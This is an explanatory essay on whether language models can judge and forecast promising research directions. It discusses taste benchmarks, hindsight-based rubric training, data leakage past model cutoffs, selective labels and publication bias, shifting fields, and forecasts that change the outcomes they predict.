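*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports a smaller test that uses authors' own recommendations instead of later papers. The test has 80 pairs of possible next steps for 19 AI papers published between December 2025 and February 2026. In each pair, one step came from the paper's own suggestions for future work and the other from a similar paper. Eight models read the project's goal, hypotheses and results, then chose a step, with each pair shown in both orders.

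The models picked the authors' step both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, and the other step both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. Guessing at random each time would pick the authors' step twice in 25% of pairs, and guessing once and repeating the answer would do so in 50%. Always picking the step whose wording was closer to the project description would have matched the authors' choice in 80% of pairs without any scientific judgment, so a high score on this test wouldn't be good evidence of taste.

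Trehan and Chopra also collected 95 choices from ten people, who agreed with the authors 61% of the time. Each person saw a pair in only one order, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the models' figures.

Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' recommendations as correct answers, and one of their examples shows why. In that example, which appears to describe Si and colleagues' work on training a model with experimental results, the authors recommended improving the system that implements the ideas. An open OpenAI model made the same recommendation. Claude Opus 4.5 instead recommended working on the training objective, so that training would improve the best ideas as well as the average. Yuksekgonul and colleagues succeeded with an objective that favors the best attempts, which suggests that this was a sensible recommendation.

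### Learning from hindsight

Developers can also use the later scientific record to correct how a model judges proposals. Fan and colleagues used privileged hindsight distillation to train the shared model that their system adapts to each researcher. This method uses a student, which is given only the proposal and the literature available at the time, and a teacher, which is also given the finished paper, later research and the community's response. Each round of training revises the student's instructions, which include a rubric (a scoring guide), conditional rules and stored lessons, but doesn't change its weights.

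1. The student scores proposals from 0 to 3 on criteria such as novelty, or picks the better of two proposals.
2. An analyzer compares the student's answers with reference answers based on later evidence and collects the mistakes.
3. The teacher uses the later evidence to diagnose these mistakes and suggests a change to the student's instructions.
4. A screening step rejects any change that reveals an outcome or relies on information unavailable at the proposal stage. The student keeps the change only if it also improves answers on separate examples.

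For instance, the student kept giving the top novelty score, 3, to new combinations of known techniques. The revised rubric gives those a 2 and reserves 3 for a fundamentally new element, such as a new way of encoding a problem. When Fan and colleagues tried the revised instructions on a proposal for a quantum optimization method, the student corrected its novelty score but lowered its generality score, which had been right.

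The average error in the student's scores fell from 0.216 to 0.183, and its agreement with the reference answers on pairs of proposals rose from 67% to 83%. To test whether hindsight caused the improvement, Fan and colleagues repeated the process with a smaller model and a teacher that couldn't see the later evidence. The smaller model's agreement was 53%, compared with 57% without any revision and 67% when the teacher had hindsight. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about 30 pairs. If so, the smaller model agreed on about four more pairs when the teacher had hindsight than when it didn't. The reference answers for pairs were the majority vote of three language models, one of them the main student model, so they may share some of its errors.

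The researchers' own choices are a more independent test. Two researchers disagreed on five of the ten pairs they both judged, and a single shared ranking must mispredict one researcher's choice in each of those five. The full personalized system predicted both choices correctly in three of the five, and the version that adjusted only the weights did so in one. Across all ten pairs, personalization raised the number of correct predictions from four to eight for one researcher but lowered it from seven to six for the other.

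### When the model remembers the answer

Leakage occurs when information from after the cutoff reaches a model that is supposed not to have it. Fan and colleagues' screening step checks the teacher's output for such information, but it can't remove what the student learned in earlier training. A recent language model's training data may include a 2023 paper and years of reactions to it. Proposals reconstructed from finished papers can also leak later information. For example, a summary of the battery laboratory's coating project written after it ended might mention only the thickness that worked.

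Telling a model to ignore later events only partly removes their influence on its forecasts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models about 470 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did better on questions they could have seen answered in training than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap.

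The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions resolved in late 2024, after one model's training data ended but before the other's did. The model that could have seen the answers had an average squared forecast error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for the model that could not, although the two did about equally well on questions new to both. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the leak. Models trained to reason at length wrote explanations that were 98.8% free of references to later events, yet they had larger gaps than the other models.

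Direct memory tests can catch some models that were trained on text from after their cutoff. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes giving a model only a date and asking about an economic outcome it could have learned only from later text. For research, *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports giving models the titles of ten papers published after the cutoff and asking what was in them. No model recognized any of the papers, but the test can't detect a model that has retained a paper's method without its title.

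The simplest dependable remedy is to use test items newer than the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events a few months after its stated cutoff, and recommends using its release date instead. Trehan and Chopra used stated cutoffs. Zhong and colleagues included two models trained before 2026, and these matched more of the 2026 ideas than the newer models did, mostly because of Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They also split the 2026 papers at Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's March 2026 cutoff. In nine of 16 comparisons, the model matched ideas better, relative to the human level, in the months it might have seen, which is about what chance would produce. Memory therefore probably didn't inflate the results much.

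With this remedy, a model released in July 2026 has only a few months of later papers to predict, which is too short a period for judging an idea that took 20 years to succeed. Developers can instead train models on old text alone, as Tshitoyan and colleagues did with their embeddings. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, one of the largest such models, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of old English-language text. Its developers, talkie-lm, say the cutoff is the end of 1930. They also trained a modern model of the same design for comparison.

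Even these models can contain information from after their cutoff dates. AI Beat (2026) reports that Talkie has some information about Franklin Roosevelt and World War II, perhaps because some documents had the wrong context or date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for this that uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A model without later information should assign lower probability to descriptions of events after its cutoff than to descriptions of earlier ones, and it should be unable to answer questions about the later events.

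The larger drawback is that dated models are less capable, because they have much less text to learn from. Wen and colleagues' training on research outcomes helped a knowledgeable model far more than a weaker one. The Decoder mentions that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested testing whether a model trained only on text through 1911 could derive general relativity. A failure might show only that the model had too little to read. Newer test items are therefore better for judging today's strongest models on short-term forecasts, and dated models are better for studying research whose value takes a long time to become clear. Screening is useful with both, since questions and rubrics written with hindsight can reveal later results whatever the model's age.

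### Whether the community chose well

Even without leakage, these tests mostly measure agreement with what researchers did next, and those researchers may have chosen badly. A model trained on the record up to 1955 could have scored well for the next 20 years by ignoring the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Language models also increasingly influence the later record they are tested against. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports an analysis of US grant proposals and awards that linked growing use of language models to more generic ideas. If researchers choose projects with a model's help, their choices will be easier for a similar model to predict.

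High agreement can count against a proposal, because it suggests that other groups will soon publish the same idea. A model that predicts the community's choices would still help a laboratory estimate how crowded a direction will become, but the laboratory might then want to avoid the directions the model rates most likely.

Zhong and colleagues accept that matching the record isn't the same as scientific merit, but they argue that the gap is unlikely to be just a difference in preferences, given the results of blind reviews. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. The papers averaged 71 out of 100 for expected success, and the proposals averaged 50. The difference was 15 points for documents that had a counterpart in the other group and 26 points for those that didn't.

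This only modestly supports using agreement as a measure of quality. Human papers that no proposal matched were rated as likely to succeed as matched papers, or slightly more likely. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. The reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have affected their scores. They may also share the community's blind spots.

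The best reply is to check a model's choices against results that don't depend on what scientists decided to study. Anubhav Jain, who worked on the thermoelectrics research, told Berkeley Lab that the method could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". Such a discovery would count as a failure if the model were scored by later papers. Tshitoyan and colleagues therefore also looked up physics calculations of the power factor, which partly determines a thermoelectric's efficiency. The ten highest-ranked compounds that nobody had linked to thermoelectrics had an average power factor of 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all such candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics.

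The calculations are only a rough guide, since their rank correlation with laboratory measurements is 0.31. The embeddings' ranking did better, at 0.59 on 83 measured compounds, but some of the abstracts may already have reported how well those compounds performed. The most convincing test would be to make and measure the highly ranked compounds that researchers had ignored.

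## The missing outcomes of research nobody pursued

Nobody has measured most of the compounds that chemists ignored, so a model has no data on how good they are. Nearly every research record has the same gap. The battery laboratory, for example, has no cycle counts for the coatings its director turned down. Such data have selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for the options somebody chose to pursue. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses the example of judges deciding whom to release on bail.

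### What a model learns from pursued ideas

A laboratory choosing among proposals wants to know the expected payoff of an idea, given its recorded features, such as its topic and method:

E[payoff | features]

A model trained on past projects estimates something else:

E[payoff | features, somebody pursued it]

The model learns how often an idea works when a researcher already thought it worth the effort, which can differ from how often ideas with the same recorded features would work if all of them were pursued. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the same distinction for decisions about people. The two rates are equal if the decision to pursue an idea depended only on the recorded features and chance, but researchers usually know things that are never recorded.

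Suppose a field has 1,000 unfashionable ideas. Somebody has seen encouraging evidence for 100 of them, such as an odd result in an old experiment, and half of those would succeed if pursued. Of the other 900, 5% would succeed. Altogether, 95 of the 1,000 would succeed, or 9.5%. Researchers risk their time on an unfashionable idea only when they have such evidence, so they pursue the 100 and succeed with 50. They pursue fashionable ideas more freely and succeed with 30% of them.

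The data do not include the odd results, so the model learns that unfashionable ideas succeed 50% of the time and fashionable ones 30%. It therefore recommends unfashionable ideas. A laboratory that followed this advice and pursued an unfashionable idea that nobody had evidence for would succeed 5% of the time. Training on a record ten times as long would make the estimates look more precise without correcting the error.

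The record can also make ideas look worse than they are, as it would if laboratories gave unfashionable ideas mainly to their least experienced students. The most direct remedy for either bias is to record why somebody chose each project, so that the evidence behind the choice becomes one of the features.

Wen and colleagues' predictor was less accurate on pairs that included an unpublished idea than on pairs from published papers. This may be partly an effect of selection, but there were few unpublished ideas, and they may have been harder to judge for other reasons.

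### Why good forecasters can look mediocre

Selection can also hide real skill. Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with payoff across all proposals, but a funder accepts mostly high-scoring ones. The accepted proposals then have similar scores, which leaves less variation for the model to explain. Statisticians call this range restriction. If payoff rises in a straight line with the score, and the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, then

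correlation among funded = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation over all proposals, and u is the spread of scores among funded proposals divided by the spread among all proposals. If selection halves the spread, a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.28, and pairwise accuracy falls from about 67% to 59%. A funder that accepted the top 27% of proposals by the model's score would halve the spread if the scores followed a bell curve, and many real funders accept a smaller share.

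Proposals are harder to tell apart once the weak ones are gone, so a lower correlation among the funded ones doesn't mean the model has become worse at judging them. Researchers gave the Oregon admissions committee the same harder test when they checked its ratings only against the students it had admitted. An evaluator can reverse the formula to estimate the original correlation, but only if the funder selected proposals by the score itself. If reviewers also used unrecorded evidence, the corrected figure could be too high or too low.

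### Results that exist but stay unpublished

Even when somebody pursues an idea, publication bias may keep the result out of print. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, measured this bias by following 221 survey experiments that a single American program, TESS, had reviewed and funded. Because they knew about every study, they could count the unpublished ones. Researchers published roughly 60% of the studies that supported all or most of their hypotheses, but only 20% of those with null results, which supported few or none.

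Authors never wrote up 65% of the null results, so most of the loss occurred before any editor was involved. Of 26 authors who explained why, 15 believed that null results had no chance of publication. Two others later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. A model trained on the literature would learn from those two successes but not from the larger studies that failed.

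The same program has since improved. In *Knowledge Production Processes*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023) surveyed people who applied to it between 2012 and 2018. Funded applicants published 46% of their null results and 75% of their significant ones, and left only 28% of the null results unwritten. Once a paper was submitted, a null result did not lower its chances of publication.

Other evidence suggests a much stronger filter. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to classify about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of the statistical papers reported only null findings in their abstracts. Briggs and colleagues estimate that significant results are 10 to 100 times as likely as null results to enter the literature, though this depends on assumptions about how many null results researchers get. In a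 psychology comparison they cite, 96% of ordinary papers had significant results, but only 44% of registered reports did, which journals accept before anyone knows the results.

How much this harms a model depends on whether the filter is the same for every kind of idea. Suppose coatings work 50% of the time and additives 20%, and successes are three times as likely as failures to be published. The published success rates will be 75% for coatings and 43% for additives. Both are too high, but coatings still rank first. If additive successes were instead 20 times as likely to be published as additive failures, the published rate for additives would be 83%, while the rate for coatings stayed at 75%, and the model would rank the two in the wrong order.

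A laboratory can undo publication bias by opening its old notebooks. No notebook contains the result of an experiment that nobody ran.

### How the bail study compared an algorithm with judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way around selective labels. Judges in New York City decide whether to release defendants before trial, partly by predicting whether they will return to court. An algorithm can make the same prediction from a defendant's record. But defendants in jail can't miss court, so the data don't show what they would have done if released. Judges also have information the algorithm lacks, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom.

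Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency among judges who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. The algorithm can start with the lenient judge's 90 and jail the ten with the highest predicted risk. This leaves 80, the same number the strict judge released, and all of them have recorded outcomes because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of these 80 miss court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge.

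The algorithm chose better. In a broader simulation, it reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In most of the analysis, "crime" meant failing to appear in court. The simulation requires stronger assumptions than the comparison between judges, because the algorithm releases some defendants whom judges had jailed. Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News.

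The comparison between judges works only where the algorithm is stricter than a person. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same limitation in lending. A bank can check a model that would have refused loans the bank made, but not one that would have made loans the bank refused. For the second kind of model, the data give only a range of possible success rates. If a research model picks 100 ideas, and the laboratory pursued 60 of them and succeeded with 30, the success rate for all 100 lies somewhere between 30% and 70%.

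A science funder could try the same method with generous and strict review panels. But funders usually send proposals to reviewers who know the subject, so a panel that seems generous may have received better proposals. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops a general version of the method and calls the assumptions needed for exact estimates overly strong. The method also provides no outcomes for proposals that even the most generous panel would reject, which might well include a neglected breakthrough.

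### Failed reactions and familiar ingredients

In 2016, Paul Raccuglia, Alexander Norquist and colleagues trained a model on nearly 4,000 reactions that Norquist's laboratory had performed over a decade. Many had failed and were recorded only in paper notebooks, according to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*. The model then recommended conditions for making crystals from ingredients the laboratory had not used before. According to ChemistryViews, its recommendations succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. This comparison shows that notebook data can support good choices, but not how much the failures contributed compared with the successes.

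Researchers have tried to fill in failed experiments that nobody recorded. *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks* (Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2019) reconstructed a typical series of failed attempts to make one porous material, so that a model could learn from them. Another team made up failures by assigning a yield of zero to random combinations of reagents, which Chemistry World reports made the model's predictions more accurate. This may be a reasonable shortcut when most random combinations do fail. But it trains the model to treat untried ideas as bad, an assumption that a laboratory looking for neglected ideas needs to test.

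Norquist's group then found that complete notebooks were not enough. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied crystals that chemists make with amines, a family of nitrogen-containing molecules. Of the 415 amines in a public database of crystal structures, the most popular 17% appeared in 79% of the structures. To test whether the popular amines worked better, Jia and colleagues chose 55 amines, popular and unpopular, and ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen acidity and quantities. They got good crystals from 17 of the 27 popular amines and 21 of the 28 others. Cost and availability didn't explain the popularity either, so chemists apparently kept using the amines they already knew.

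To see how these habits affect a model, Jia and colleagues trained one model on 467 reactions that students had chosen, including those that failed, and another on 370 of the random reactions. Both sets used the same 37 amines. On 110 new reactions with other amines, the first model was right 69% of the time and the second 79%. Always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time, so the first model had learned very little from the students' reactions that helped it predict the new ones.

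The new reactions also had random conditions, which favored the second model, but those conditions are closer to the full range a chemist could try. The two models disagreed on 23 reactions. The model trained on the students' choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 worked. A laboratory relying on that model would have skipped those 16 and never learned that they worked.

### Giving more weight to rare choices

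If a laboratory can't run new experiments, it can try to correct its existing data. Inverse-probability weighting counts each result more heavily the less likely somebody was to pursue that kind of idea:

estimated average payoff = (1/N) × Σ payoff(i) / e(i), summed over pursued ideas i

N is the number of ideas, pursued or not, and e(i) is the probability that somebody would pursue an idea with the features of idea i.

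Suppose a laboratory has 100 familiar additives and 100 unusual ones. It tests 80 of the familiar ones, with an average payoff of 5, and 10 of the unusual ones, with an average payoff of 2. The plain average of the 90 results is about 4.7. If each familiar result is weighted to represent 1.25 additives and each unusual one to represent 10, the estimated average for all 200 falls to 3.5.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) names two assumptions that make exact estimates possible. One is that, among ideas with the same recorded features, the missing outcomes are missing at random. The 1,000 unfashionable ideas violate this assumption. Researchers pursued a tenth of them, so weighting would count each of the 50 successes as ten and give an estimate of 500, when the true number is 95.

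The other assumption is overlap: every kind of idea has some real chance of being pursued. If nobody ever tests a certain kind of electrolyte, there is no result to weight. If the chance is one in a thousand, a single lucky result is weighted to represent a thousand ideas. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the experts knew. It proposes treating consistent rejection by experts as if it were an outcome. This is sensible where experts are reliably right, but for decades it would have labeled the bacterial theory of ulcers a failure.

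### Creating the missing outcomes

A laboratory can avoid these assumptions by trying some ideas it would otherwise reject. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) connects selective labels to bandit problems, in which each choice produces data as well as a payoff.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied this approach to job applicants at a Fortune 500 company. Ordinary screening algorithms favor applicants who resemble people the company has hired successfully, and learn little about anyone else. Their algorithm adds what MIT Sloan describes as an "exploration bonus" for applicants whose quality the company knows least about, much as an upper-confidence-bound rule does. It chose better candidates for interviews than the company's existing process, as measured by how many the company would eventually hire. This measure still depends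 on the company's own judgment, so it is closer to a journal's acceptance than to a cycle count. The test also relied on records of past applicants.

An exploration bonus helps a laboratory learn about unfamiliar ideas, but a person still decides which of the recommended ideas to pursue and may again use unrecorded evidence. Choosing at random prevents this and gives every idea a known chance of selection, which weighting requires.

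Some funders, including the Health Research Council of New Zealand, already use lotteries to choose among proposals that pass a basic review. If a funder drew 20 of the 1,000 unfashionable ideas, it could expect about two successes where the model had predicted ten, which would be enough to show that the model was wrong. Twenty fashionable projects would have produced about six successes, so the funder would give up about four successes to learn this. Lotteries are much less useful for measuring rare breakthroughs. If one idea in a thousand opens a new field, a funder would need thousands of draws to learn which kinds of idea do so more often.

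Lotteries also leave gaps, because their results apply only to proposals that passed the review, and researchers may never submit an idea they expect reviewers to dislike. But the funder can compare what winners and losers go on to do, which provides evidence of how much of the funded work would have happened anyway, something research records rarely show.

Funders can learn something similar by following the proposals they reject. Moniz and colleagues had survey responses on 437 proposals that TESS had declined. The applicants had pursued 324 of them anyway and, by the time of the survey, had analyzed data for 268. Of these, 64% had a significant main result, compared with 57% of the funded studies. Chance could explain the difference, so there is no sign that the reviewers had picked the hypotheses most likely to succeed. This is weak evidence against the reviewers, however, because a significant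 result isn't necessarily important and the applicants who carried on may have had the best of the rejected ideas. Most of them also used cheaper samples.

### When it is cheap to try everything

Selective labels cause the least trouble when an experiment costs only a few dollars. If testing an idea costs $7, an AI company that can automate small experiments could test 1,000 randomly chosen rejected ideas for $7,000. OpenAI's model attempted every problem on a list of about 4,000, so nobody had to guess how it would have done on any of them. In *Rolling the dice again*, Schrier and Norquist describe a robotic chemistry system for making a family of crystals and ask, "what if we could just do all the reactions?"

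Testing every option is possible only for small sets. Ten variables with five settings each give almost ten million combinations, so even a robot has to test a sample. A random sample would at least include conditions that chemists habitually avoid.

Choosing projects at random is impractical for larger decisions. A drug company can't put randomly chosen proteins through clinical trials because of the expense and the risk to patients. A laboratory won't spend five years on a research program it expects to fail, and an AI company won't use its largest training run to test an idea it expects to fail. Small versions of these projects can supply some of the missing outcomes, but the model then learns what works at small scale, which may not work at full scale. Testing also can't supply outcomes for ideas that nobody has thought of.

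Automated execution can also produce wrong labels. In Si and colleagues' experiments, twice as many of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran when it wrote the code itself as when GPT-5 wrote it, which means many of the recorded failures came from the code rather than the idea. People make the same kind of mistake. Palmer probably missed the stomach bacteria he was looking for because he chose a stain that hid them.

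## What happens when the research that pays off changes

Even a complete record of outcomes covers only past research. The relation between an idea's features and its success can change over time, which statisticians call nonstationarity. When it changes, a forecaster that was right about last year's ideas may be wrong about next year's.

### Three kinds of change

New kinds of ideas can appear. If the battery laboratory's model has learned only from liquid electrolytes, its scores for solid ones are guesses based on very different examples. Those scores could be wrong, just as superhuman Go programs can misjudge positions unlike those they trained on.

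How well a kind of idea works can also change over time. For much of the 2000s, computer vision researchers usually got better results from other methods than from neural networks. A forecaster trained on the record up to 2011 would probably have given a low rating to a proposal to train a large neural network. In 2012 such a network won the field's leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, largely because more labeled images and faster chips had become available. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

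A research direction can lose its value even faster. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's October release included a proof, which made a new step toward the first proof much less valuable. Moshkovitz still thinks a proof with a more natural construction may exist, and finding it could be worthwhile for a different reason.

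Finally, the meaning of the success measure can change. Suppose the battery laboratory buys faster chargers, which wear cells out sooner. A cell that lasts 900 cycles on the new chargers is better than one that lasted 900 on the old ones, but a model trained on both sets of numbers would give them the same score.

### Taste as a stock that depreciates

Oliver Sourbut compares research taste to capital that researchers build up through experience and that loses value as the frontier moves. Each discovery takes researchers a little further from the cases that formed their intuitions. He expects the loss to be slow in steady fields and possibly very rapid in AI.

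A simple equation, which is not Sourbut's, shows how much the speed matters:

lessons next year = (1 − d) × lessons this year + new lessons

Here d is the share of lessons that go out of date each year. If a model starts with 1,000 lessons from the literature, about 350 will still hold after ten years in a slow field where d is 0.1, but only about one will in a fast field where d is 0.5. A laboratory that adds 20 lessons a year will eventually have 200 current lessons in the slow field and 40 in the fast one. The supply of new experiments therefore soon matters more in a fast field than the size of the old record.

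Sourbut's main question is how far taste generalizes within a field, or equivalently, how large d is. He also asks how much a model learns from each experiment, how that changes as models grow, and how soon extra thinking about an experiment's design stops helping. Some of what researchers know should last longer, such as the habits of planning for novelty and keeping an open mind. Sourbut thinks these habits also carry over between fields.

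### The citation judge on papers from 2025

Tong and colleagues trained their citation judge on papers published through 2024 and tested several versions of it on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, which is a direct test of how fast learned taste goes out of date. The table compares two of these versions, each built on a different language model, with the same models before citation training.

| Model | Main test, untrained | Main test, trained | 2025 papers, untrained | 2025 papers, trained |
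|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7% | 82.7% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5% | 81.5% | 59.3% | 73.9% |

One judge kept its accuracy, while the other lost almost eight points, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Three smaller Qwen2.5 judges lost about as much.

The most likely explanation is that the Qwen3 model's general knowledge was more recent. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, before any of the test papers, while the Qwen3 model came out in July 2025 and may have been trained on some of them. Memorizing particular papers can't explain most of its success, because it was still right on 81.4% of the 194 pairs from September to December 2025. But those papers appeared at most five months after the model did, while the Qwen2.5 judge assessed papers up to 15 months newer than itself.

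More than half of the Qwen2.5 judge's decline also appears in the same model without citation training. The gain from that training shrank only from 18.0 to 14.6 points for Qwen2.5 and from 13.0 to 11.4 for Qwen3. The judges' background knowledge apparently became outdated faster than what they learned from citations. If so, a developer could recover much of the loss by repeating the training on a newer model.

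The 2025 pairs also differed from the main test's pairs in ways unrelated to time. In mathematics and some smaller fields, Tong and colleagues lowered the minimum gap between papers from 32 citations to 12, and closer pairs are usually harder to judge. Computer science and physics kept the 32-citation minimum. The Qwen2.5-32B judge's score fell by 12 points in computer science and by less than two in physics, which fits Sourbut's account if computer science moves faster. But the untrained model shows just as large a difference between the two fields, so the cause may be the particular pairs or what the model had learned before this training.

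The training labels may also have helped the judges. The training papers end in 2024, but Tong and colleagues appear to have collected their citation counts in December 2025. If so, the labels reflected what researchers cited in 2025, which a forecaster at the end of 2024 could not have known.

So the test shows that learned judgment doesn't fail as soon as the papers are new, at least for predicting early citations. It is much weaker evidence about abrupt change. If an upheaval like that of 2012 comes once in 20 years, a test on one randomly chosen year has a 95% chance of missing it. Average accuracy can also hide failures on the cases that matter most. If 3% of the pairs depended on a new kind of idea and the judge got all of them wrong, its accuracy would drop by only about 2.5 points. A better test would train judges on records ending in 2000, 2005 and 2010, with citations counted only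 up to those dates, and then track each judge's accuracy year by year.

### When the forecast changes the result

A forecaster can change which research pays off. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. In one example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

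They call a model performatively stable if no other model would fit better the outcomes that result from using it:

θ* = the θ that minimizes E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Here θ stands for a model's adjustable numbers, Z for a case and its outcome, and D(θ*) for the cases and outcomes that arise when people act on the model θ*. If θ* is stable, retraining it on D(θ*) gives back the same model.

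One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a biased coin, can be adapted to citations. Suppose half of all battery papers become highly cited, and 62% of those on coatings do. A laboratory network then starts publishing a model's forecasts. For every point by which the forecast for coatings exceeds 50%, more chemists take up coatings and cite earlier papers on them, which raises the true rate by a quarter of a point:

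rate for coatings = 62% + 0.25 × (forecast − 50%)

The first model forecasts 62%, and the rate rises to 65%. After retraining, the model forecasts 65%, and the rate rises to 65.75%. With further retraining, both settle at 66%. Coatings are no better than before, and four of the 66 points come from the forecast itself, but anyone who checked the model's record would find it perfectly accurate.

A stable model doesn't necessarily have the smallest errors. If the model forecast 74%, the rate would rise from 66% to 68%. The forecast would be six points too high, but its average squared error would fall from 0.224 to 0.221, because an outcome that happens 68% of the time is easier to predict than one that happens 66%. A developer who rewarded a widely used forecaster only for accuracy could therefore be rewarding it for exaggerating.

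The network's influence could be measured by withholding the forecasts for randomly chosen topics and comparing their citation rates with those of the other topics. Cycle counts are safer labels than citations because a forecast can't change how long a finished cell lasts, though it can still influence how much money and skill go into making later cells.

A recommendation can also raise a direction's citations while lowering its payoff to any one laboratory. The neglected project described earlier had an expected payoff of 3.6 before costs, largely because few others were working on it. If the recommendation attracts enough rivals to cut the share that depends on the laboratory from nine-tenths to a fifth, the expected payoff falls to 0.8.

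### Narrower topics

If similar tools lead many scientists to similar topics, the record used to train the next forecaster will also become narrower. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for such narrowing in 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. A language model identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

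Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then comparing how widely samples of papers were spread. The AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than the others, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, so more of them may have been duplicating work.

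The narrowing is small, and it comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Hao and colleagues also say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the tools they studied analyze data rather than recommend projects. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls AI's net effect on scientific creativity theoretically ambiguous, because AI may make it easier to search near existing work but make distant searches rarer.

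Their evidence about the cause is more relevant to forecasters. AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful, and was almost unrelated to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. A research forecaster will also be most reliable on topics with long records. If laboratories prefer its confident recommendations, those topics will get still more data and the others will fall further behind.

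### When papers become easy to write

A published paper used to be a sign that somebody thought its problem was worth months of work. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because this is no longer a safe assumption. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them.

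STOC now limits each author to five papers and makes submissions public, with the authors' names. It also requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author presents the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, even with the new limit, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two conferences. The count doesn't show how many of these AI wrote, and some of the growth may come from researchers who understand their results and are producing more of them.

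A large increase in easy papers can make acceptance a weaker sign of importance, even if reviewers judge as well as before. Suppose half of the earlier 800 submissions were important, but only a tenth of the additional 865 are. Suppose also that reviewers approve 80% of the important papers and 20% of the rest. The share of approved papers that are important would fall from 80% to 62%. A model that learned to predict acceptance from older papers could keep predicting it well while a smaller share of the papers it recommended were important.

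Citations may lose meaning in the same way. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the citations in the AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture were often irrelevant. If such papers become common, a citation will be weaker evidence that anyone found the earlier work useful.

Institutions may also decide to reward different work. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) urges mathematical organizations to decide which activities to encourage now that AI can solve research problems, and to reward those activities in hiring and publication. If they do, records of past hiring and publication will be a poor guide to what mathematicians value.

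### How a forecaster could keep up

The most obvious remedy is to keep retraining the model on new results. This should work for gradual change, but if a project's value takes five years to become clear, even a model retrained every night is learning from choices made five years ago. Retraining also depends on somebody trying the newly promising ideas first. A model retrained every month would have learned to favor neural networks soon after 2012, but only after researchers had taken the risk of working on them.

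Retraining also has limits when the forecasts influence the results. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function has a suitable shape. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this guarantee is lost if any of the conditions fails. Even a stable model may not help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model is the one with the largest errors once people act on it.

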